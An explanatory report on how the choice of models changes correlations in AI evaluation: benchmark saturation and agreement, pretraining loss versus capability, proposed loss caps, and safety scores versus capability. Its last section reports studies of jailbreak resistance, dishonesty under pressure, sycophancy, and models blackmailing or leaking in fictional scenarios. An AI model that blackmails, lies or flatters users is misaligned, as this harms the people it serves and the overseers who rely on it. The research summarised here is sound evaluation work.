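According to their abstract, saturation increases as benchmarks age. Of the benchmarks up to two years old, 43 per cent were saturated, compared with 55 per cent of those more than five years old, but the difference is not statistically significant. The true relationship could be stronger, because the sample is partly selected on the outcome. Developers have little reason to keep reporting a benchmark that all their models pass, so old benchmarks that saturated quickly may never have reached five reports.

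A regression using age, test size and several other features to predict the saturation index had an R² of 0.88. This seems high, since most of the features had no reliable relationship with saturation. One reason may be that the model had many predictors and only 60 benchmarks. Another is that test size is part of the formula for the index. A larger test has a smaller standard error, which raises D and lowers the index even when the gap between models stays the same.

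Akhtar and colleagues also found no meaningful difference in saturation between public benchmarks and those that keep their questions private. Only eight benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence that secrecy makes no difference.

### How the choice of models affects benchmark correlations

The choice of models matters as much as the choice of tasks. Epoch AI analyzed 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI treats these correlations as evidence of a single underlying capability, and they are the main reason for combining benchmarks into the ECI.

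Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks covering many years of models tend to correlate more highly, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. METR's results run from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. But Fiction.liveBench includes only models released since December 2024, so they are closer in ability and other benchmarks may rank them differently.

The formula for combining correlations between and within groups shows how large this effect can be. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.95 between generations of models but at only 0.20 among models of the same generation. If differences between generations make up 80 per cent of the variance in both, the overall correlation is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20, or 0.80. If the standard deviation between generations is only a quarter as large in a second sample, the share of variance between generations falls to 20 per cent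 and the overall correlation falls to 0.35.

Some of the individual correlations were also calculated from very few models, since Epoch AI required only five models in common for each pair of benchmarks. Two unrelated rankings of five models have a rank correlation of 0.70 or more about 12 per cent of the time. The median across all pairs is more reliable than any single correlation, but averaging doesn't remove the effect of release dates, which shifts most of the correlations in the same direction.

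The difference between 0.79 and 0.68 is therefore hard to interpret. Either a strong general ability or a wide range of release dates would make the two figures similar. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would help distinguish these explanations.

### A correlation that changes sign

A change of sample can even turn a positive correlation negative. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) analysed the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face collected thousands of models' scores on six benchmarks. The six include MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about long passages such as murder mysteries.

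| Sample | Models | Rank correlation of MATH and MuSR | After controlling for model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full leaderboard | 4,576 | about 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Curated sample | 188 | -0.635 | -0.625 |

The size-controlled figure for the full leaderboard uses the 3,502 models whose size Sha and Zhao could determine. The smaller sample contains the models with public scores for each part of each benchmark, and it over-represents well-known models. Sampling error can't explain the negative correlation in this sample, because the correlation's 95 per cent interval runs from -0.71 to -0.54.

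Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to model size. At least 161 of the 188 models have 14 billion parameters or more, while the full leaderboard covers a wider range. Larger models generally do better on both benchmarks, so including small models raises the correlation. If size correlated with each benchmark at about 0.5, controlling for it would produce the observed drop from 0.5 to 0.32.

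But a difference in model size can't explain why one correlation is positive and the other negative, because after controlling for size they are still far apart, at 0.32 for the full leaderboard and -0.625 for the curated sample. Sha and Zhao also divided the full leaderboard into seven groups, some of them by size, and found a positive correlation in every one. Within the curated sample, the correlation was -0.68 among models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and -0.30 among larger ones. Sha and Zhao advise people choosing among models of similar size to expect those with higher MATH scores to have lower MuSR scores, but their results for the full leaderboard don't support this as general advice.

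The curated models must differ from the rest in some other way. Sha and Zhao suggest selection or style of training. A simple model shows how either could work. Suppose a model's MATH score is its general ability plus a specialisation in mathematics, and its MuSR score is its general ability minus that specialisation. Ignoring noise, the correlation is

r = (Var(ability) - Var(specialisation)) / (Var(ability) + Var(specialisation))

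A correlation of 0.5 means that general ability has three times the variance of specialisation, while a correlation of -0.635 means that it has only 0.22 times the variance. If the spread of specialisation is the same in both samples, the spread of general ability must be about 3.7 times as large in the full leaderboard as in the selected sample. Models of similar overall quality differ mostly in what they are good at.

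Choosing models by their overall results would narrow the spread of ability in this way, much as admissions decisions made test scores and research experience negatively correlated in Small's simulation. Selecting the 188 models with the highest average MATH and MuSR scores out of 4,576 would change a correlation of 0.5 between the two scores to about -0.43, if the scores were normally distributed. Nobody is known to have chosen the curated models by that average, and even doing so wouldn't produce the correlation of -0.635. The curated models probably also vary more than usual in how developers trained them.

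The correlations among all six benchmarks offer a clue to that variation. On this leaderboard, MATH and the instruction-following test IFEval require a model to write out its answer, while the other four benchmarks are multiple choice. In the curated sample, six of the 15 pairs of benchmarks had clearly negative correlations, and all six paired a written benchmark with a multiple-choice one. The two strongest positive correlations were both between multiple-choice benchmarks. The sample may have mixed models trained to follow instructions with models that were not, which would explain this pattern, but testing that would require each model's training history.

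The sign of the correlation has practical consequences for average scores. If two standardised scores correlate at r, their sum has a variance of 2 + 2r and a covariance of 1 + r with each score. The sum therefore correlates with each of them at

√((1 + r) / 2)

In the full leaderboard, where MATH and MuSR correlate at about 0.5, an average of the two would correlate with each at 0.87 and summarize the models well. In the curated sample it would correlate with each at only 0.43, which makes it a poor summary of those models. Sha and Zhao prove that no other positive weights can give a higher correlation with both benchmarks.

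### Testing whether benchmarks agree

Designers often validate a new benchmark by showing that it ranks models much as an established one does. Yotam Perlitz and colleagues called this benchmark agreement testing in *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right* (2024). They analysed more than 40 benchmarks and showed that choices such as which models to compare can substantially change the result.

Repeating the comparison on different groups of models shows which agreements are robust. BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 academic subjects, had a rank correlation of 0.96 in the full Open LLM Leaderboard. Across Sha and Zhao's seven groups, it ranged from 0.88 among models with at least 30 billion parameters to 0.97 among models in the Qwen family. By the R² identity, we would expect the drop from 0.96 to 0.88 if the spread of ability were about 1.8 times as large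 in the full leaderboard as among the larger models. The agreement between these two benchmarks is therefore much more robust than any claim about MATH and MuSR.

Sha and Zhao also measured how many independent differences between models the six benchmarks capture together. They sorted the models by average score and examined 500 at a time. The benchmarks captured the fewest differences among models well above the average, and more among the weakest and the very strongest. To check that narrow ranges of scores weren't responsible, they rescaled each benchmark's scores to have the same variance in every group. This stops benchmarks with a wide spread of scores from dominating the result, but it can't undo range restriction, because it doesn't change the correlations between benchmarks.

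Agreement also looks stronger when one benchmark is part of the other. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and report a rank correlation of 0.97 between results on that subset and on the full benchmark. The shared questions raise this figure, and so does the wide range of model scores, which start as low as 55 per cent. The top nine models' single-try scores span only 4.4 points. With 112 questions, the 95 per cent margin of error on each score would be roughly 3 to 5 points, so the subset would often rank the leading models differently than the full benchmark does.

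### What a high correlation hides at the top

A correlation across many models gives little guidance about two models that are close together. Suppose the scores on two benchmarks are normally distributed. The chance that the model ahead on one benchmark is also ahead on the other depends on the size of its lead:

| Lead on the first benchmark (standard deviations) | Correlation of 0.73 | Correlation of 0.90 |
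|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93% | over 99% |
| 1 | 77% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 56% |

Even when two measures have a correlation of 0.90, a lead of a tenth of a standard deviation on one predicts which model leads on the other barely better than a coin toss. Leads among frontier models are often this small. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the ECI and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A difference of a few points on the ECI may not mean much, since Mantell and Stewart (2026) give Fable 5.1 a score of 166 in *The Epoch Brief*.

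Epoch AI has also tested models on work its staff do, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded them by the standards it applies to people. In October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks, and Hong and colleagues report that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65 per cent. The following month's test included their successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were nearly level at the top of the ECI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra still averaged 65 per cent, 17 points behind Fable 5.2. Neither model met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

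The ECI could be an excellent predictor across all models and still fail to predict this gap, because models with equal ECI scores scatter around the line. With the residual standard deviation of 6 points from the first analyst's programming test, two such models would typically differ by about 8.5 points. A gap of 17 points would be unusual but not extraordinary.

The size of the gap is uncertain with so few tasks. If the November test also used 11 tasks, and the gap between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 0 to 34 points. The result is good evidence that equal ECI scores don't guarantee equal performance at work, but only a rough estimate of the gap between these two models.

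On Humanity's First Exam, the same two models finished in the opposite order. Kelly and colleagues ranked 18 models by how often they would answer all four versions of a question correctly four times in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4 per cent, and Fable 5.2 came ninth with 73.7 per cent. Refusals and answers cut off for length explain only about 3 points of the difference. The two models were closer on single attempts, with 97.8 and 93.4 per cent correct respectively.

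An average over several benchmarks doesn't settle which model is best either. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the overall order of the 4,576 models hardly changed, but the leading model dropped to fourth place. Random changes to the weights of the six benchmarks produced a different leader 38 per cent of the time. The model that led with equal weights ranked 441st on MATH.

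## Compute, pretraining loss and capability

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In later training, it learns to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant, often through reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards successful attempts at tasks. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts held-out text after the first stage. It falls so steadily as training compute (the number of calculations used in training) increases that a fitted curve can have an R² close to 1. Compute and pretraining loss are less closely related to the finished model's abilities, and estimates of how closely depend on which models are in the sample.

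The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so researchers also call the loss log-perplexity. With natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

### Scaling laws and small errors

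A scaling law is a curve fitted to the losses of models trained with different amounts of compute. A common form is

L = E + A / C^α

Here L is the loss and C is compute. E is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text isn't fully predictable. A sets the size of the remaining loss, and α sets how fast it falls as compute increases. If E is zero, the relationship is a straight line with slope -α on logarithmic axes. Jared Kaplan and colleagues fitted such a law in 2020 and found an exponent of about 0.05, so the loss halves when compute increases a millionfold.

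Over a range that wide, R² is high even if the errors are large enough to matter. The table assumes an exponent of 0.05 and models spread evenly over the range on a logarithmic scale.

| Typical error in loss | Equivalent error in compute | R² over a millionfold range | R² over a tenfold range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | factor of 1.2 | 0.998 | 0.92 |
| 2% | factor of 1.5 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| 5% | factor of 2.7 | 0.94 | 0.32 |

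Small errors in loss become large errors in compute because the conversion raises them to the power 1/α, which is 20 here. A 5 per cent difference in loss is also a big difference between models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, lists many of the figures that Anthropic released on its own models in December 2026. An unreleased model from November had a loss of 0.225, about 5 per cent lower than the 0.237 of Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. It scored 6.9 points higher on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI, which is more than five months of improvement at the frontier at the rate Epoch AI measured after April 2024.

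A fit over a narrow range is also a poor basis for extrapolation, because different curves can look almost the same within that range. Suppose the true loss is 1 + 1/C^0.1, where C is compute, and a developer trains three models with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute. Their losses are 2.00, 1.79 and 1.63. A straight line on logarithmic axes, which leaves out the floor of 1, fits these losses with an R² of 0.999. For a model with a million units of compute, the line predicts a loss of 1.08, but the true loss is 1.25. Reaching 1.08 would take about 70,000 times that much compute.

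Scaling laws usually describe models trained by the same method, but developers keep changing their methods. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the log-perplexity of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year. Extending the earlier line from February to November 2026 gives a further drop of less than 0.02, whereas the later line drops by about 0.12 over the same period. The earlier line's R² measures only how well it fits the models up to February 2026, so even a high value would not have indicated that the rate was about to change.

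### From loss to benchmark accuracy

A developer can forecast a model's loss accurately and still not know which questions it will answer correctly. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, using five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. One family consisted of eight Pythia models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For each question, they calculated the correlation between compute and score across the models in a family, and repeated this at each step in converting probability to accuracy.

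The first measure was the log probability of the correct answer, out of everything the model could have written. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of the questions. Turning log probabilities into probabilities keeps them in the same order, so it doesn't affect rank correlations. The next step considered only the listed answers and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, which reduced the share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 to about 40 per cent. Marking the model's most probable answer as right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

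The large drop occurs because the rescaled probability also depends on the wrong answers. Suppose a question has two options, and a larger model raises the probability of the correct one from 0.10 to 0.20 and of the wrong one from 0.08 to 0.25. The correct answer's log probability improves, but its share of their combined probability falls from 56 to 44 per cent, so the larger model gets the question wrong.

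The correlations drop further for accuracy partly because a right-or-wrong score is coarse. If only the largest of eight models answers a question correctly, accuracy increases with compute as consistently as it can, but the rank correlation is only 0.58. A finer score wouldn't solve the whole problem, though. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities, and the correlations were about as low as for the rescaled probabilities.

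These correlations are for single questions, so they are weak evidence of how well compute predicts an average score. Averaging over questions cancels much of the fluctuation in individual wrong answers, just as averaging over tasks and attempts raised R² for METR's data. Schaeffer and colleagues cite earlier researchers who found clearer trends when they combined dozens of benchmarks.

Loss and accuracy can also rank models differently because loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that choosing the model with lower perplexity doesn't always select the more accurate one. For example, one model might answer 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and always give its answer a probability of 0.60, while a second answers 85 per cent correctly and always gives its answer a probability of 0.99. The first has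 a perplexity of 1.81 and the second 2.01, so the less accurate model looks better. A more confident model has lower perplexity only if its accuracy is high enough to justify the confidence.

### How much of the difference between models does compute explain?

People often claim that compute explains a certain share of AI progress. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) estimated such shares for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They asked whether leading developers have a lasting advantage from proprietary techniques or succeed mainly by using more compute.

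They fitted the equation

log-odds of score = constant + slope × log(compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual

The score is a model's result on MMLU-Pro, and its log-odds are ln(p/(1 - p)), where p is the score as a fraction. This transformation removes the limits at 0 and 100 per cent. The period effect captures technical progress shared by all developers, the developer effect captures what is specific to one developer (the "secret sauce"), and the residual captures what is specific to one model. A Shapley decomposition divides R² among the factors by adding them in every possible order and averaging how much each one raises R².

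Compute accounted for 32 per cent of the variation in performance across all 809 models and 45 per cent among the 122 models from ten major developers. Mertens and colleagues also split those 122 models into a higher-compute half and a lower-compute half. Across the four samples, developer effects accounted for 14 to 34 per cent of the variation and shared progress for 3 to 10 per cent. The remaining 32 to 47 per cent was specific to individual models.

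The share of variance explained by compute depends on the sample's range of compute, just as R² depends on the spread of any predictor. If the other factors are unrelated to compute and keep the same variance, doubling the spread of log compute would raise the share from 32 to 65 per cent, and halving it would reduce the share to 11 per cent. A spread only 1.3 times as large would account for the increase from 32 to 45 per cent. Another explanation, from Mertens and colleagues, is that leaving out small developers removes some of their idiosyncrasies, which would raise the share by reducing the other variation. The two percentages alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

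Splitting the 122 models at the median level of compute has the opposite effect, lowering the share of variance that compute explains. If log compute is normally distributed, each half has about 60 per cent of the original spread, and with the same relationship compute would explain 23 per cent of the variance instead of 45. Mertens and colleagues note that the split limits the variation in compute, and shared progress accounts for more of the variation within each half.

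The slope is more useful than any of these shares for predicting what extra compute would do. A tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, which would take a model from 50 to 69 per cent on MMLU-Pro. The residuals are also large in practical terms. Among models from the same developer and period, a model at the 10th percentile for efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th. With equal compute, the more efficient model would score 78 per cent if the less efficient one scored 50.

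The paper's best-known figure is that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance differences at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues took the best model of the first period and the best of the last, added up the parts of the equation for each, and calculated compute's share of the total. It was 77 per cent for the earlier model, from Meta's Llama family, and 88 per cent for GPT-4.5. The 80 to 90 per cent figure isn't a share of variance, so it doesn't conflict with the 32 per cent.

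Compute's share of a gain in log-odds depends on the model used as the baseline, because the logarithm of compute has no natural zero. Suppose the other factors add 1 to a model's log-odds. Compared with a model that used a thousandth of the compute, compute adds 3 × 0.79 = 2.37, which is 70 per cent of the total gain. Compared with one that used a hundred-thousandth, it adds 5 × 0.79 = 3.95, which is 80 per cent. A comparison between the two top models is easier to interpret. Their training compute differed by a factor of nearly 5,000, and Mertens and colleagues calculate that this difference alone could account for the whole improvement in the top score.

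More recent evidence suggests a smaller role for the size of a single training run. Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute developers need to reach the same capability falls by a factor of about six each year. The shared progress that Mertens and colleagues found amounts to a factor of about 3.5 per year, but it excludes gains from developers' own techniques. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to 机器之心, Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, considers pretraining loss a much better guide to capability than total training compute.

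The disclosure matters for regulation because AI laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for their strictest duties. It also affects studies like that of Mertens and colleagues. Anthropic says outsiders had often overestimated how much compute its models used. If such errors vary at random between models, they flatten the fitted slope and reduce the share of variance that compute appears to explain.

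### The proposal to limit pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using loss to help developers slow down. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most modern AI methods use intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that developers should therefore compare their models by perplexity. Developers would adopt common limits based partly on loss and commit not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

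Loss has practical advantages over benchmarks. It summarises broad ability in one number, it doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki also published OpenAI's loss results on held-out data from its codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

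A steady fall in loss doesn't show which abilities will appear at which level of loss. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities the models on OpenAI's chart would have at each level. A limit of 0.70 would therefore rely on a guess about what models can do beyond it.

Kaplan replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's figures in return, but argued against using it as the basis for a limit. The main reason is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. These are some of the figures behind the argument, with capability measured on Anthropic's version of the ECI:

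| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The companies measured loss on different data and in different units, so only comparisons within each company are meaningful. A loss limit between 0.876 and 0.902 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound.

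Kaplan also argues that developers could easily make their measured loss worse, for example by changing how they lower the learning rate at the end of pretraining or by leaving the test data in a slightly different format from the training data. This would do little harm to their business, because customers don't pay for low loss. The AI researcher Vladimir Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that can never output the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be highly capable. A strong correlation between loss and capability in past models is weaker evidence about future ones if developers have a reason to break it.

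### What models with equal loss can show

The three Sonnet models have the same loss to three decimal places, so we can't use them alone to estimate how capability changes with loss. Across the ten Claude models for which 机器之心 gives both figures, including the Sonnets, loss and capability have a correlation of -0.98 (R² = 0.95), and the residual standard deviation is about 5 points. The Sonnets' capability scores also have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so their differences are no larger than we would expect from the scatter around the regression line.

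The four OpenAI models in the table have a correlation of 0.08 between loss and capability score. Adding GPT-6.2 Astra, which has a loss of 0.761 and a score of 176.4, changes the correlation to -0.88. Someone who cited only the first four models could conclude that loss was irrelevant, while someone who cited all five might conclude that it accounted for 77 per cent of the variance in capability. With so few models, neither correlation is a good estimate for OpenAI's models in general.

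Models with equal losses can, however, show whether something other than loss affects scores. The Sonnets' scores rose by 10.5 points while their loss stayed the same, so something else must have caused the increase. The same is true of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3. GPT-4.5 is further evidence. Its lower loss should have put it about 7 points ahead of o3, based on the line through all five OpenAI models, but it scored 12 points lower. Kaplan attributes gains of this kind mainly to large-scale reinforcement learning.

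Later training is therefore an omitted cause in any fit that uses loss alone. It lowers R² if it is unrelated to loss, but if it improves as loss falls, it can raise R² and overstate the effect of loss. The second case may have happened in the Claude data. Across all ten models, a drop of 0.01 in loss goes with a gain of about 10 points. Among the seven from 2026, it goes with only 5.6 points, although R² is still 0.90. The steeper slope comes largely from comparing the Sonnets with models released more than a year afterwards, and Anthropic had improved its later training in the meantime. As with METR's time horizon and ECI, part of the correlation must also come from both measures improving over time.

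The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has not fallen in proportion to their gains in capability. Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved greatly. Since early 2026 loss has fallen about seven times as fast as before, but ECI growth hasn't sped up by nearly as much. If ECI had grown by 15.5 points a year in both periods, each drop of 0.01 in loss would have gone with a gain of 7 points before early 2026 and only 1 point since. A limit on loss can't correspond to a fixed level of capability if the gain per unit of loss changes that much.

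The reason the rate changed is still unclear. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis from METR researchers that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures only how well a model predicts the next token, while benchmark scores for reasoning models also depend on how much they gain from working through a problem at length. METR published the hypothesis as a research note, which received less review than its usual reports.

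Some of the change could come from how loss is measured. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact, because OpenAI measures loss on code and recent models may have trained on more code. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve but notes that the held-out dataset is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, which would affect comparisons of older and newer models if the published figures don't correct for it.

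### Capability gains at fixed perplexity

If developers agreed to a limit on loss, the important question would be how fast capability could still increase below it. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The sample consisted of 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the perplexity of each one's base model, meaning the model before later training, and fitted

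ECI = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

The coefficient c, the yearly gain in ECI for models with the same perplexity, was 6.9 points (95 per cent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same era, so capability at fixed perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as the frontier (95 per cent interval 35 to 75).

Including release date partly addresses the omitted-cause problem, because later training generally improves with time. The fit's R² of 0.90 measures how well perplexity and date together predict ECI, not how accurately the method separates their effects. Separating them is harder because newer models usually have lower perplexity too. The interval for c is a better guide to the uncertainty. Errors in measuring perplexity would probably make the estimate of c too high, because the fit would attribute some of perplexity's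 effect to date. Ivanov found that calculating perplexity on code, web text or a mixture of other data hardly changed the result, which is some evidence that Ord's concern about code doesn't apply to these models.

Ivanov concludes that, if the result applied to the leading closed models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, but stresses that it may not apply to them. The 6.9 points describe 19 models of many sizes and quality levels, while the 13.3 points describe the frontier, so the numerator and denominator come from different groups, which could affect the estimate. There was also no cap during the 18 months in the data. A cap would give developers more reason to invest in later training, and capability at fixed perplexity might then rise faster than 6.9 points a year.

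Such gains can be much faster. The Sonnets improved by 10.5 points between June 2024 and February 2025 with no measurable change in loss. That is about 16 points a year, about as fast as the whole frontier was moving. But this is only one series, which Kaplan chose to make a point, and it ends with Anthropic's first reasoning model. The switch to reasoning produced a jump in capability that developers can't repeat every year, so 16 points is a poor forecast of long-run growth under a cap. Still, the series shows that a cap might have done little to slow progress in those eight months.

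## Safety scores and general capability

Researchers usually correlate safety scores with capability to find out whether a safety benchmark measures anything that ordinary capability benchmarks don't, or whether models become safer or more dangerous as they improve. Either answer can change with the sample of models and with how the benchmark scores behaviour.

### The safetywashing study

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) worried that a developer could train a larger model, see its safety scores rise and present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. They called this safetywashing.

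The capability score combines models' results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of results along which the models differ most. Across 26 chat models, this single score captured 71 per cent of the variance in the 12 benchmarks. The models ranged from a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen-1.5 to Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B.

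Ren and colleagues next calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, scoring every benchmark so that higher meant safer. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.60 to 0.93 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.58 to 0.92 |
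| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 | 0.53 to 0.91 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids social stereotypes | 0.29 | -0.12 to 0.61 |
| GCG | Resists automated jailbreaks | -0.28 | -0.61 to 0.12 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | -0.67 | -0.85 to -0.34 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks hazardous biological knowledge | -0.88 | -0.95 to -0.70 |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. Ren and colleagues give no intervals, so the intervals in the table are rough calculations that treat the 26 models as independent.

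Ren and colleagues call correlations with capability low if they are below 0.40, including some clearly negative ones, such as the -0.67 for sycophancy. For comparison, their capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. About half of the safety benchmarks had high correlations, and they advise developers not to use those benchmarks as evidence of progress on safety. The correlations near zero are less certain. The results for CrowS-Pairs and GCG are compatible both with no relationship and with a correlation of about 0.6 in magnitude.

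According to the abstract of the conference version of *Safetywashing*, the capability component "largely explained" the variance in many safety benchmarks. That is fair for ETHICS, where it explains 68% of the variance. But the high-correlation group also includes Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, where the correlation is 0.62 and the component explains only 39%.

Safety scores on ETHICS and WMDP correlate with general capability in opposite directions because both benchmarks test knowledge, but a right answer counts as safe on ETHICS and as unsafe on WMDP. Together, the results suggest that more capable models know more about both ethics and weapons, which is unsurprising and doesn't show how the models behave.

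Whether a benchmark falls in the high or low group also depends on how much the sampled models vary in capability. If MT-Bench scores have a linear relationship with capability and constant scatter, the correlation of 0.79 would fall to about 0.54 in a sample with half the spread of capability, and to 0.30 with a quarter. MT-Bench would then be classified as largely separate from capability in a study of similarly capable models.

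The choice of score can also create a correlation. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration and found that the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a purer measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. Suppose a model is right with probability p on every question and always states p as its confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score, the average squared error of its stated confidence, is p(1 - p). That is 0.24 for a model that is right 60 per cent of the time and 0.09 for one that is right 90 per cent of the time. The second model gets the better (lower) score only because it is right more often.

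adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, summarised the study in a forum post, and a commenter called nostalgebraist questioned its use of both correlation and slope. Once capability has a standard deviation of 1, the slope is just the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of the safety score. A benchmark with a correlation of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 1 point rises by 0.9 points for each standard deviation of capability. One with a correlation of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 20 points rises by 7. The second would be more useful for safetywashing, although its correlation counts as low. adamk agreed that the variance of the safety scores was a more natural way to make the paper's point about slope.

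### Later studies of specific behaviours

Later studies relate models' capability, training compute or size to narrower kinds of behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares models' GPQA scores with their resistance to attacks. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) compares training compute with honesty under pressure to lie. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) compares size with sycophancy in small models that judge images.

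*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured capability by combining scores on GPQA and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. It compared this measure with how often models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and with how safely they responded to harmful requests that used jailbreaks.

| Behaviour | Source | Models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
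| Resisting attacks | UK AI Security Institute | 19 | 0.31 | -0.17 to 0.67 |
| Honesty | *The MASK Benchmark* | 27 | -0.60 | -0.81 to -0.25 |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Wang and colleagues | 40 | -0.16 | -0.54 to 0.22 |
| Safety under jailbreaks | Wang and colleagues | 41 | 0.34 | 0.03 to 0.60 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | *SycoPhantasy* | 6 | 0.96 | 0.69 to 0.996 |

A positive correlation means that more capable or larger models behaved more safely. Wang and colleagues calculated their own intervals, and the others are approximations based on the coefficient and the number of models.

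The Institute reports an R² of 0.097, calls this "minimal correlation" and concludes that improvements in capability don't reliably lead to stronger safeguards. It doesn't state how many models it used, but its joint paper with the company Gray Swan AI, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), covers 19. With 19 models, the true R² could be as high as 0.45. The joint paper calls the correlation "non-negligible" but discounts it, partly because o3-mini and o4-mini were similarly capable yet differed a lot in robustness. Such pairs show that other factors matter, but they would also occur if there were a real trend with scatter around it.

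The result is even less certain because some models share a developer, and models from the same developer tend to have similar safety training. The competition that supplied the attacks covered models from eight developers. In the extreme case, counting each developer as a single observation, the interval would run from -0.50 to 0.83.

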